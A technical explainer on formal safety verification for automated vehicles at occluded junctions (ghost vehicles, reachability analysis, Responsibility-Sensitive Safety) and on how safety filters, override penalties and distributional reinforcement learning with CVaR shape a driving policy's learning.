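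In the example, the ego vehicle starts in a safe state, since it could stop with 6 m to spare. If it brakes for a second and its view is still 30 m, it will be travelling at 6.5 m/s, 6.75 m before the zone. Continuing to brake gently would then fail verification, because the car would be too close to stop and would clear the zone only 0.16 s ahead of the ghost vehicle. Holding speed would give a gap of 0.42 s, which also fails, but accelerating would give 0.60 s, which passes. The car is therefore allowed to accelerate just after braking, because it can get through the zone quickly from this position. If its view had shrunk to 20 m instead, no action would pass, but the emergency stop it had verified a second earlier would still work.

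That stop works whatever happens in the crossing lane, but a manoeuvre for leaving the zone depends on a prediction of when other cars could arrive. If a passing truck blocks the view when the ego vehicle is halfway across, a layer without memory will place a new ghost vehicle right beside the zone, even though that stretch was empty a moment earlier. The layer should therefore complete the manoeuvre it has already verified instead of recalculating.

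Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, found a milder form of this problem in simulation, where the ego vehicle slowed down more than necessary when a passing car hid a lane that had been partly visible. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) removes such impossible cars by keeping a hidden position and speed only if a car could have reached them without the sensors detecting it in earlier frames.

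### Reachability analysis: following every possible future

A single ghost vehicle can represent every hidden car only because all cars keep to their lanes and the ego vehicle has only two ways to escape. Reachability analysis needs neither simplification. It computes every state a system could reach from its possible starting states under any permitted steering, braking and acceleration.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) applies worst-case verification to complete planned trajectories. The method calculates all the road space that the ego vehicle and other road users might occupy at each moment. If the ego vehicle's space never overlaps with theirs, the plan is safe. Every plan must also end with a stop in a safe place, which serves as the fail-safe manoeuvre. The car follows its old plan while the computer checks a new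 one, and it switches only if the new plan passes.

Althoff and Dolan's method also accounts for the ego vehicle's deviation from its plan, which can come from sensor noise, wind, the road surface and steering errors. A fixed safety margin would have to be large enough for a violent swerve, where the deviation can exceed a metre, and a margin that large would stop the car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles. Althoff and Dolan instead compute the deviation separately for each manoeuvre, and they tested the method on a Cadillac at Carnegie Mellon University. Kamran's check has no comparable term for the ego vehicle, apart from its fixed margins.

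Ordinary simulation cannot replace this calculation, since a situation has infinitely many possible futures. Simulating only the extreme values of Althoff and Dolan's seven state variables and two inputs would take 2⁹ = 512 runs, even without uncertain parameters, and would still miss inputs that vary over time. The computation time of their method is proportional to the length of the plan. Other road users add computation, and their number keeps changing. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a coarse, cautious result and refines it while time remains. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) states that an exact calculation can be intractable even for simple dynamics, and it uses a grid that slightly overstates where hidden objects could go.

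The harder problem is that the sets grow quickly. Orzechowski and colleagues, whose treatment of hidden vehicles Kamran simplified, place an imagined vehicle at each relevant edge of the view, with any speed from zero to 110% of the limit and a range of possible headings. If tyres can produce 10 m/s² in any direction, a car's position after t seconds is somewhere within a circle of radius ½ × 10 × t². The radius is 5 m after 1 second and 25 m after 2.25 seconds, the time their ego vehicle needs to stop from 9 m/s at 4 m/s². A gentler stop at 2 m/s² would take 4.5 seconds, and the radius would be 101 m. Lane and speed limits shrink these circles considerably, but a more comfortable fail-safe manoeuvre still makes the car reject more plans, so 4 m/s² was a compromise.

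In one of their simulations, a container at a T-junction hid the main road until the ego vehicle was about 2 m from joining it. A planner that ignored hidden cars kept its speed, saw a car too late and could not have avoided a collision if that car had been speeding by 10%. When the planner accounted for a hidden vehicle, the ego vehicle slowed down in time and stopped. With no car coming, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s. The simulations covered only three scenarios, all with perfect sensors, so they illustrate the method but do not measure how often it prevents crashes.

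Verification methods usually limit the sets by assuming that road users obey traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes computing everywhere a car could physically go, then removing what traffic rules forbid. Althoff and Dolan do the same, but once a road user is seen breaking a rule, they stop assuming that this road user will follow it.

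Even if other road users are assumed to obey traffic rules, the positions they could reach can cover the whole road. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, note that a verifier may therefore often reject plans as potentially unsafe and leave the car without a safe one. They instead verify only the first part of a plan and attach a fail-safe trajectory at the last moment the car could still escape. The car can then follow an ambitious plan for another fraction of a second, as long as it has a fail-safe trajectory at the end. They ran this in real time on a BMW 7-series. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the same idea into a larger decision system, in which each component that proposes a trajectory must also supply a fail-safe one.

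Kamran's check needs much less computation because it considers only the closest car in each crossing lane and the car in front. The computation therefore grows with the number of lanes, not with the number of cars or the length of the plan. The saving comes from replacing the growing sets with a simple formula. Kamran and colleagues attribute it to predicting just one time step, which is slightly misleading because the leave test also predicts when the other car will arrive, perhaps several seconds later. The formula works only while cars stay on known paths, so it could not handle a driver who swerves around an obstacle or a pedestrian who may walk in any direction.

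### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: counting on others to respond

Both methods so far require the ego vehicle to avoid colliding with other road users, whatever they might lawfully do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also gives other drivers a duty to respond. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof of safety because showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software could mean starting again.

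They also point out that no car can be absolutely safe. One in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars on all sides, has no action that would stop the others from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes a crash. Its central rule is a minimum distance to the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it may accelerate before it responds. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

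Take two cars at 13.9 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 13.9 + 1 + 15.9²/8 − 13.9²/16 = 13.9 + 1 + 31.6 − 12.1 = 34.4 m.

An automated car that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of only 9.7 m. If the front car might stop instantly (an infinite b_max), the slower-reacting car needs 46.5 m. Depending on its parameters, the formula can require almost any degree of caution, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set those parameters.

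RSS checks whether the current distance is safe, without mapping out every road user's possible futures. If the distance is unsafe, RSS prescribes a proper response, such as braking by at least b_min after the response time. The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again. The ego vehicle can check the other cars one at a time and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so computation grows only linearly with the number of cars.

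Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into conditions that a computer can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that the rules for following another car prevent collisions, and extended the proof to executable code. The proof covers motion along the lane, but not junctions or hidden cars.

At a junction, RSS lets a car without priority enter if the car with priority has room to stop. Kamran's leave test assumes that the other driver may accelerate and never brakes for the ego vehicle, yet RSS is not always the more permissive of the two. If the ego vehicle is standing half a metre before a 4 m zone and can accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 2.1 s to get clear. With the half-second margin, the leave test then requires a car approaching at 13.9 m/s to be at least 36 m from the zone. RSS is stricter here,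 because with the first set of parameters above that car needs 46.5 m to stop. If the zone is 12 m wide, the leave test requires 56 m, while the RSS distance is still 46.5 m. RSS therefore helps most where crossing takes a long time, provided that the other driver brakes.

RSS also has to assume a maximum speed for hidden cars. Without one, a car out of view could always be going fast enough to cause a crash, so the ego vehicle could never join a main road.

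Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people drive by common-sense rules, which they may not do. The objection is fair, but it also partly applies to their own method, which verifies plans against lawful behaviour. Both methods make some allowance for misbehaviour they detect. Pek and Althoff adjust their predictions, while RSS requires the ego vehicle to evade if it can do so without causing another crash. The methods differ most clearly in how much they rely on other drivers to react to the ego vehicle.

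### What the guarantee leaves out

All three methods prove that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision if their assumptions hold. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others behave in any way the traffic rules allow. The guarantee does not rule out collisions caused by drivers who break those rules, for example by speeding.

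In the worked example, with 40 m of visible lane, an ego vehicle that holds its speed for a second and then accelerates leaves the zone after 2.10 s. A hidden car has to cover 38 m to reach the zone, so the margin absorbs speeding up to 18.1 m/s, or 65 km/h. A driver doing 70 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h could therefore hit the ego vehicle unless they braked. If the ghost vehicle drove at 110% of the limit, as in Orzechowski and colleagues' simulations, holding speed would fail with a gap of 0.39 s, but accelerating would still pass.

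Undetected objects are a more serious omission, because no margin covers them. The layer places a ghost vehicle where the view ends but treats the visible part of the lane as empty unless the sensors detect something, so it ignores a motorcycle in plain view if they miss it. Althoff and Dolan list the detection of all relevant road users as their first assumption. Kamran's three worst cases also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, though Kamran suggests they could be added.

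The allowance for sensor error has a similar limit. It is always sufficient in Kamran's simulator, where the noise never exceeds three standard deviations. If the noise followed a full normal distribution, about one reading in 740 would overestimate the distance by more than that. With independent errors and a reading every 0.3 seconds, this would happen about every four minutes for each car in view. Most of these errors would be only slightly too large, and the margins would often absorb them. But real sensor errors tend to persist, and a sensor that consistently overestimates distance could lead the check to allow unsafe actions for several seconds at a time.

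The ego vehicle may also perform worse than assumed. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road, the stop that the layer approved in the example takes 7.04 m instead of 5.28 m, and the car stops 0.29 m inside the conflict zone.

Making every bound more generous may not solve the problem. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that bounds on what others can do may be too conservative in some cases and still fail to represent other cases. For example, assuming that a car is travelling at 80 km/h behind every parked van would stop the ego vehicle at most junctions and still not account for the missed motorcycle.

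The layer's main remedy is to brake, but none of Kamran's worst cases involves the car behind. If the ego vehicle stops from 8 m/s at 4 m/s², a driver following at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, needs a gap of at least 12 m. Orzechowski and colleagues leave out traffic behind the ego vehicle because they consider the rear driver to blame for such a crash, unless the ego vehicle has just cut in. Adding the car behind to the worst cases would not be straightforward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but found that this could conflict with the need to slow down if the car in front was braking at the same time.

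## What happens to learning when the verification layer rejects an action?

When the verification layer rejects an action, what the car does instead and what the training algorithm records both affect what the policy learns. Krasowski and colleagues group the ways of enforcing a safe action set into masking, replacement and projection.

### Masking, replacement and projection

At the junction from the worked example, with 36 m of the crossing lane visible, the ego vehicle may brake or accelerate at 1.5 m/s², but it may not hold its speed. Suppose a half-trained policy assigns probability 0.2 to braking, 0.5 to holding speed and 0.3 to accelerating.

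Masking removes the unsafe action before the policy chooses. The algorithm rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, the car might then brake with probability 0.4 and accelerate with probability 0.6. A DQN has no probabilities to rescale, so it takes the safe action with the highest Q-value. The maximum in the Bellman equation must also include only safe actions. Otherwise the network would value the next state by an action the car can never take there.

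Replacement lets the policy choose any action and substitutes another if that one is unsafe. The substitute can be a fail-safe manoeuvre, as in Kamran's layer, or an action drawn at random from the safe set. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Here braking and accelerating are equally far from holding speed, so the designer needs a rule for ties.

| What the car does | Brake gently | Hold speed | Accelerate | Emergency stop |
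|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Replacement by a fail-safe manoeuvre | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Projection, with ties going to braking | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Finer control would not solve the problem with projection. If the policy could choose any acceleration between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², the layer would allow it only to brake or accelerate at more than about 1.06 m/s². Projection would turn a proposal to hold speed into braking, but a proposal to accelerate at 0.1 into accelerating at 1.06. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) rule out such jumps by assuming that the safe action set is convex, which here means that it has no gaps. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly approximate safe sets by convex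 ones. At this junction, though, a convex set would have to exclude either the braking actions or the accelerating ones, so the layer would reject safe actions only to prevent such jumps.

The methods also require different computations. Masking requires checking every action, which is easy when there are only three. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues map the policy's whole range into a smaller safe box with the same centre. This also fails if the safe set has a gap. Replacement requires finding only one safe action. Projection requires solving an optimization problem at each step, and in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, small numerical errors sometimes left that problem without a solution.

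### What the learner records

Suppose the policy proposes holding speed and the verification layer brakes instead. The simplest training record pairs the proposed action with what happened next. From this record, the network learns that proposing to hold speed leads to braking in this situation, which is true as long as the layer stays in place. But if the layer substitutes the same gentle braking that the policy could have chosen, both proposals end up with the same value, so training does not favor the safe one.

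The algorithm can instead record the executed action. This describes the car's motion correctly but provides no data about holding speed, so the network has to infer the value of that action from similar situations. If the inferred value is high, the policy will keep proposing the action. Recording the executed action also causes a problem for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy's own choices.

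A third option is to record the policy's own action and subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the rejected action is rewarded less than the safe one. The algorithm can also store both the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action without one.

The enforcement method determines which actions end up in the training data. With fail-safe replacement, half of the data in the example above would come from emergency stops. Projection concentrates the data on the edge of the safe action set. Random replacement spreads the data across the set, which helps exploration but makes the car behave more randomly than its policy. Masking preserves the relative probabilities the policy assigns to the safe actions.

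*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, but a simple alternative avoids the problem. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Q-learning needs no change if it records the policy's own action, but methods that adjust the policy's parameters directly should account for the projection in their updates.

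### How the methods compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and every method used the same set of safe states. Random disturbances pushed the drone around within known limits.

The table gives the quadrotor results for three of the algorithms, measured after training. Each cell shows the mean reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the layer changed the action. TD3 is an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience.

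| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27, 27% | −0.34, 41% | −0.26, 5% |
| Fail-safe replacement with penalty | −0.31, 8% | −0.19, 1% | −0.20, 5% |
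| Projection | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25, 26% |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33, 44% | −0.24, 2% | −0.22, 26% |

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned the highest reward, and adding a penalty improved both replacement and projection. But the ranking varied by algorithm, with masking the best method for TD3 and the worst of the protected methods for continuous PPO. Standard deviations are as high as 0.16, so many of the differences mean little.

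Which action was recorded had a much clearer effect. When discrete PPO with random replacement recorded the executed action instead of the one it had chosen, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the share of steps the layer had to correct rose from 2% to 82%. The same change did not harm TD3, as expected, because TD3 can learn from actions it did not choose.

Neither task involves traffic. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues list 18 driving studies among 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning, but only a few compare enforcement methods. In one, Wang (2022) found that an agent using masking with discrete actions reached the goal less often than one using projection with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the coarse choice of only three actions may explain this; Kamran also uses three. In another, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that an agent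 learned cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. These results do not show which method suits a junction best.

### The interference penalty

Projection is the clearest example of why a penalty can help. With only 30 m of lane visible, the ego vehicle must brake at more than about 1.06 m/s². Projection replaces every proposal that falls short of this, from gentle braking to full acceleration, with the same action, which earns the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The estimated value is the same for all these proposals, so it gives the learner no direction in which to change them.

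A common remedy is to subtract w × (proposed action − executed action)² from the reward, where w is a weight. Proposing to hold speed then lowers the reward by about 1.1w, and proposing full acceleration lowers it by about 6.5w, so the learner receives a signal that holding speed is the smaller error.

In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, such penalties clearly improved A2C, a relative of PPO, at balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor. They slightly reduced its performance when it had to steer around obstacles to a goal, where the best route passes close to what the constraints forbid. Crossing in front of traffic also involves passing close to what the constraints forbid. A large penalty weight w could make the pendulum policy much worse.

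Markgraf and colleagues also built the projection into the policy, so that training could calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. Action aliasing then harmed deterministic policies more, and several training runs failed to converge. Adding penalty terms fixed this and sometimes gave the best results of all, but the computation took 3 to 12 times as long.

Kamran and colleagues use a constant penalty. Their reward is 1 for reaching the far side, −λ for an action outside the safe action set, and 0 otherwise. They also end the training episode at each override, because the policy may not be able to choose the emergency jerk, in which case the network could not record it as its own action.

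This reward has the same form as a collision penalty, with an override in place of the crash, so the limits from the earlier van example still apply. A policy with λ = 1 goes when the chance of an immediate override is below 12%, and one with λ = 10 goes only when it is below 2%. An unnecessary override is far less serious than a crash, so accepting a 12% chance of one may be reasonable. But overrides are also far more common, because the layer reacts to cars that might be there. With λ = 10, the penalty would therefore make the policy too cautious again, and it would pass up many gaps it could have used.

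Ending the episode after an override acts as an extra penalty, which makes the policy more cautious still. In reality, a car that has to stop can try again. Suppose it then gets across after 60 steps, which is worth 0.547. With λ = 1, the policy would accept a 17% chance of an override if the episode continued afterwards, but only 12% if it ended. Without the explicit penalty, it would accept 79% if the episode continued and 26% if it ended. Ending the episode also gives the policy no practice at driving on after an emergency manoeuvre, which it has to do once training is over.

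Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to choose. They cite an aircraft autopilot study by Lazarus and colleagues, in which higher penalties made behaviour more conservative, while lower ones produced faster policies with more interruptions. They describe their own DQN, trained with λ = 1, as balanced. Yet it crossed much more slowly than the rule-based agent, which used the same verification layer, so the layer alone cannot account for the delay.

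### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

A layer that overrides the policy's unsafe actions does not have to limit what the policy can learn, though engineers often assume it must. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a layer, which they call a safety filter, does not reduce long-run performance if it is perfect.

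Their definition starts from the largest set of states from which the car can be certain to avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it cannot take the car out of this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the filter and the world's response to each action do not change over time.

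The proof compares two problems. In the first, the policy may propose anything, and the filter φ converts the proposal before the car acts. The best value of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

In the second problem, the policy may choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The filter can output any safe action and no unsafe one, so both maxima are taken over the same executed actions. Suppose braking is worth 0.55 and accelerating 0.66, and the filter turns holding speed into braking. Proposing to brake or hold speed is then worth 0.55, and proposing to accelerate is worth 0.66. The maximum is 0.66, the same as if holding speed were not an option. The two equations are therefore identical, and because of the discount factor they have only one solution. A policy whose return is within ε of the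 best in the filtered world is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the car keeps the filter.

The filtered world is itself an ordinary learning problem, so if an algorithm is proven to converge on such problems, the proof still applies. Q-learning with a table of values has such a proof, but deep networks such as Kamran's DQN generally do not. For them, the theorem shows what they could achieve but doesn't guarantee that they will achieve it.

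Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small wheeled robot either drove to a goal between four pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and two kinds of filter. One filter simulated 100 steps ahead to check that the robot could still stop safely, and the other used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe.

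The simulation-based filter allowed no violations during training, while the network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The filtered policies matched or exceeded both baselines. In the circling task, the robot with the simulation-based filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

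These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly, because both filters relied on learned approximations and were not known to be perfect, and because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy. The tasks were also easy for a filter because the pillars and the wall did not move, so stopping was always safe, whereas a car that stops in the conflict zone is in danger.

### Does the theorem hold for driving?

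Kamran's layer rejects more actions than a perfect filter would under the same assumptions. It bans waiting between two lanes and allows for hidden cars that earlier observations rule out, though its assumptions require neither. Those assumptions do require it to allow for a hidden vehicle behind every van.

The same proof applies to a stricter filter that allows fewer actions but always leaves a safe one, because both equations change in the same way. Training can then reach the best policy the filter allows, but it cannot recover the performance lost relative to the best policy under a perfect filter. For example, if the layer delays the car's arrival until step 50 when it could safely have arrived at step 20, the return falls from 0.818 to 0.605, a loss of 26%.

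According to the theorem, the long-run performance loss comes from the filter being stricter than necessary. This holds only if training finds the best permitted policy for the reward that engineers care about, and Kamran's slow DQN shows that training may fail to do so.

A penalty for overrides should not matter in the theorem's setting, because the best safe policy never needs to propose an unsafe action. In Kamran's simulator, the policy can be penalised whatever it proposes. The measured position of an approaching car may jump several metres closer from one moment to the next, so that none of the policy's three actions passes the check. The layer then has to use an emergency manoeuvre that the policy could not have chosen. To avoid such penalties, the policy has to keep its distance from the layer's limits, which makes driving slower. Random exploration has a similar effect during training,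 because a policy that operates close to the limits will sometimes cross them by chance.

The theorem guarantees the best return, but that does not ensure a smooth ride if the reward counts only arrival. An optimal policy could then constantly propose unsafe actions and rely on the verification layer to brake. The rule-based agent's jerky crossings show how uncomfortable such heavy reliance on the layer can be.

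A better reward might penalize the jerk of the action the car executes. The penalty would then be small for a gentle correction and large for an emergency stop. Kamran's constant λ penalizes both equally, even though the interference measure used to evaluate the policies squares the jerk. A jerk-based reward would still satisfy the theorem's assumptions if the state included the car's current acceleration.

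### Learning from the corrections

An override also provides information about what the policy should have done, which a penalty discards. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAR-Flow, a method that uses this information. The policy learns first from recorded drives and then while driving. It proposes a nearby point to drive towards, and a safety filter plans a short trajectory to that point. If the trajectory would break the clearance rules or leave the vehicle without a backup, the filter chooses another point.

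SOAR-Flow stores the policy's proposal, the executed action and whether the filter intervened. The network that estimates returns learns from the executed action, because that action produced the reward. The policy learns to move its proposal closer to the filter's correction. It can do this because the proposal and the correction are both target points, whereas Kamran's emergency jerk may have no equivalent among the policy's actions.

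Imitating corrections does not help a car that made its mistake several seconds earlier, for example by approaching too fast. A second network therefore predicts how much the filter will have to intervene from now on:

P = (1 − γ_P) × E[ι₀ + γ_P ι₁ + γ_P² ι₂ + …],

where ι is 1 at each step with an override and 0 at every other step, and γ_P discounts later overrides. With γ_P = 0.9, chosen here for illustration, an override now adds 0.1 to P and one ten steps later adds 0.035. The policy learns to prefer actions with a low P. This is still a penalty on interference, but its weight falls as the predicted interventions become rarer. A policy that rarely needs correction can thus go back to pursuing its reward, while the filter continues to check every action.

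Li and colleagues tested SOAR-Flow in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with five training runs of a million steps each. Before this training, the policy had only imitated recorded drives. It completed 70% of its test runs safely with the filter off, and the filter corrected 3.3% of its steps when on. After training with SOAR-Flow, the policy completed 100% of its test runs safely with the filter off, and the filter corrected 0.7% of its steps when on. The filter corrected 5.0% of steps when training left out learning from corrections, and 2.0% when it left out the prediction of future overrides. A version that learned only from estimated returns became worse than the policy it started from, and the filter corrected 37% of its steps.

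The fixed controller that the filter is based on also completed every simulated run safely, and its return was almost the same as SOAR-Flow's (350.0 against 352.3). The learned policy had a larger advantage on a real uncrewed ground vehicle. It completed a figure-of-eight course around two obstacles in 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller, and kept slightly more clearance. On a corner it had not practised, it succeeded only slightly more often, in 19 of 20 trials compared with 17 of 20 for the controller.

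The vehicle's tasks were to steer around obstacles, where a policy can learn to avoid nearly all corrections by planning a better path. At a junction with a hidden lane, some rejections depend on sensor noise or on when a passing truck blocks the view. The predicted interventions might therefore never fall close to zero, and the penalty would then persist.

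## How does a distribution of returns let the risk level be set at run time?

An ordinary Q-network stores only the average return of each action, so a penalty for crashes or overrides fixes the policy's caution during training. If the network stores the whole distribution of returns instead, the engineer or the car's own software can choose after training how much weight to give bad outcomes.

### What an average hides

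Suppose going returns 0.9 nine times in ten and −1 once, while waiting always returns 0.6. The average return is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71 for going and 0.6 for waiting, so a DQN chooses to go. An action that returned 0.71 every time would have the same Q-value as going, even though it would never end badly.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average. If α is 0.1 or less, the worst outcomes of going are all failures, so its CVaR is −1. For larger α, they include every failure and some of the successes:

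CVaR_α(go) = [0.1 × (−1) + (α − 0.1) × 0.9] / α = 0.9 − 0.19/α.

Waiting has a CVaR of 0.6 at every α. Going has the same CVaR at α = 0.19/0.3 ≈ 0.63, so a car that maximizes CVaR goes when α is above this value and waits when it is below. At α = 0.5, for example, going has a CVaR of 0.52, so the car waits.

When an action has only two possible outcomes, CVaR multiplies the probability of the bad one by 1/α, capped at 1. At α = 0.5, a 10% chance of failure counts as 20%, so the CVaR of going is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. With these returns, the car goes whenever the probability of failure is below about 0.158α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 lowers the maximum acceptable probability of failure from 15.8% to 1.6%, much as a larger penalty would, but without retraining.

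Very rare crashes are as much of a problem for CVaR as for penalties, because an acceptable crash probability of one in a million would require an α of about 0.000006. Kamran and colleagues leave collision avoidance to the verification layer, so in their system the return of −1 represents an override, and α mainly sets the trade-off between speed and comfort.

### Learning the whole distribution

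Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out of the Bellman equation. If Z(s, a) is the random return of action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. Chance enters through the reward R, through the next state S′ and action A′, and through the return that follows them.

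Suppose that after the car moves off, the crossing lane is empty 80% of the time, and the return from there is always 0.9. Otherwise another car is coming, and the return is 0.9 or −1 with equal probability. Moving off itself earns no reward, and γ = 0.99. Moving off then has a 90% chance of returning 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and a 10% chance of returning −0.99. The equation mixes the return distributions of the possible next states, scales the returns by γ and adds the reward, so success and failure stay separate outcomes instead of being averaged into one number.

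Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly brings any initial guess closer to the true distribution. When the policy changes during training, only the averages are guaranteed to converge. For example, if one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability, both average 0, and the learned distribution can switch between the two forever. The distribution describes only the randomness of the traffic (aleatoric uncertainty), not the uncertainty that comes from having little training data on rare situations (epistemic uncertainty).

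A network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm approximates it. Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, C51, fixes 51 evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each. If the returns run from −1 to 1, they are 0.04 apart. Discounting turns a return of 0.92 into 0.911, which lies between the fixed returns 0.88 and 0.92. C51 splits the probability of 0.911 between them, assigning 77% to 0.92 and 23% to 0.88. The designer has to know the range of possible returns in advance.

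QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, which are quantiles. The quantile at level τ, F⁻¹(τ), is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes do not exceed. With ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the lowest one for going is −1 and the other nine are 0.9. With only four, the lowest level is 0.125 and all four quantiles are 0.9, so the failures disappear from the distribution. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles, so an isolated failure rarer than one in 400 would disappear too.

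### One quantile update

To learn a quantile, QR-DQN compares its current estimate θ with a sampled target, which is the reward plus the discounted return of the next state. With u = target − θ, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

For a low quantile, overestimating therefore costs far more than underestimating by the same amount. The corresponding update, with step size η, is

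θ ← θ + ητ if the target is above θ, and θ ← θ − η(1 − τ) if it is below.

With τ = 0.05, θ = 0.40 and η = 0.1, a sampled target of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and raises the estimate by 0.005 to 0.405. A target of −1 gives a loss of 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 and lowers the estimate by 0.095 to 0.305. Since failures make up a tenth of the samples, the average change is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, and the estimate drifts down towards −1. For τ = 0.15, the same samples give an average change of +0.005, so that estimate drifts up towards 0.9 and the two quantiles separate.

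QR-DQN usually smooths the loss by making it quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ. The best version on Atari games used κ = 1. That threshold would be too large for returns between −1 and 1. The 5% quantile in this example would settle at about −0.53 instead of −1, making the failure look much milder than it is.

### Reading CVaR off an implicit quantile network

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the quantile level an input. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the observation and any τ between 0 and 1, and outputs each action's return at that quantile. A small layer takes 64 cosine functions of τ, and its output multiplies the features extracted from the observation. Each training step draws new levels at random and applies the same kind of loss as QR-DQN. In tests on six Atari games, eight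 levels for the current state and eight for the next were enough to get most of the long-term benefit.

To estimate the average return of an action, the software draws levels between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. To estimate CVaR, it draws them only between 0 and α. In symbols,

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ.

If α = 0.5 and the levels are 0.04, 0.13, 0.22, 0.36 and 0.47, the return for going is −1 at the first level and 0.9 at the other four. The average of the five returns is 0.52, as before.

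Kamran and colleagues instead define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below F⁻¹(α). The two definitions agree for smooth distributions but not for this one. At α = 0.5, F⁻¹(α) is 0.9, and no outcome exceeds that, so their formula gives the ordinary average of 0.71. Their method avoids this problem by sampling the quantiles, so it is more accurate than the published formula.

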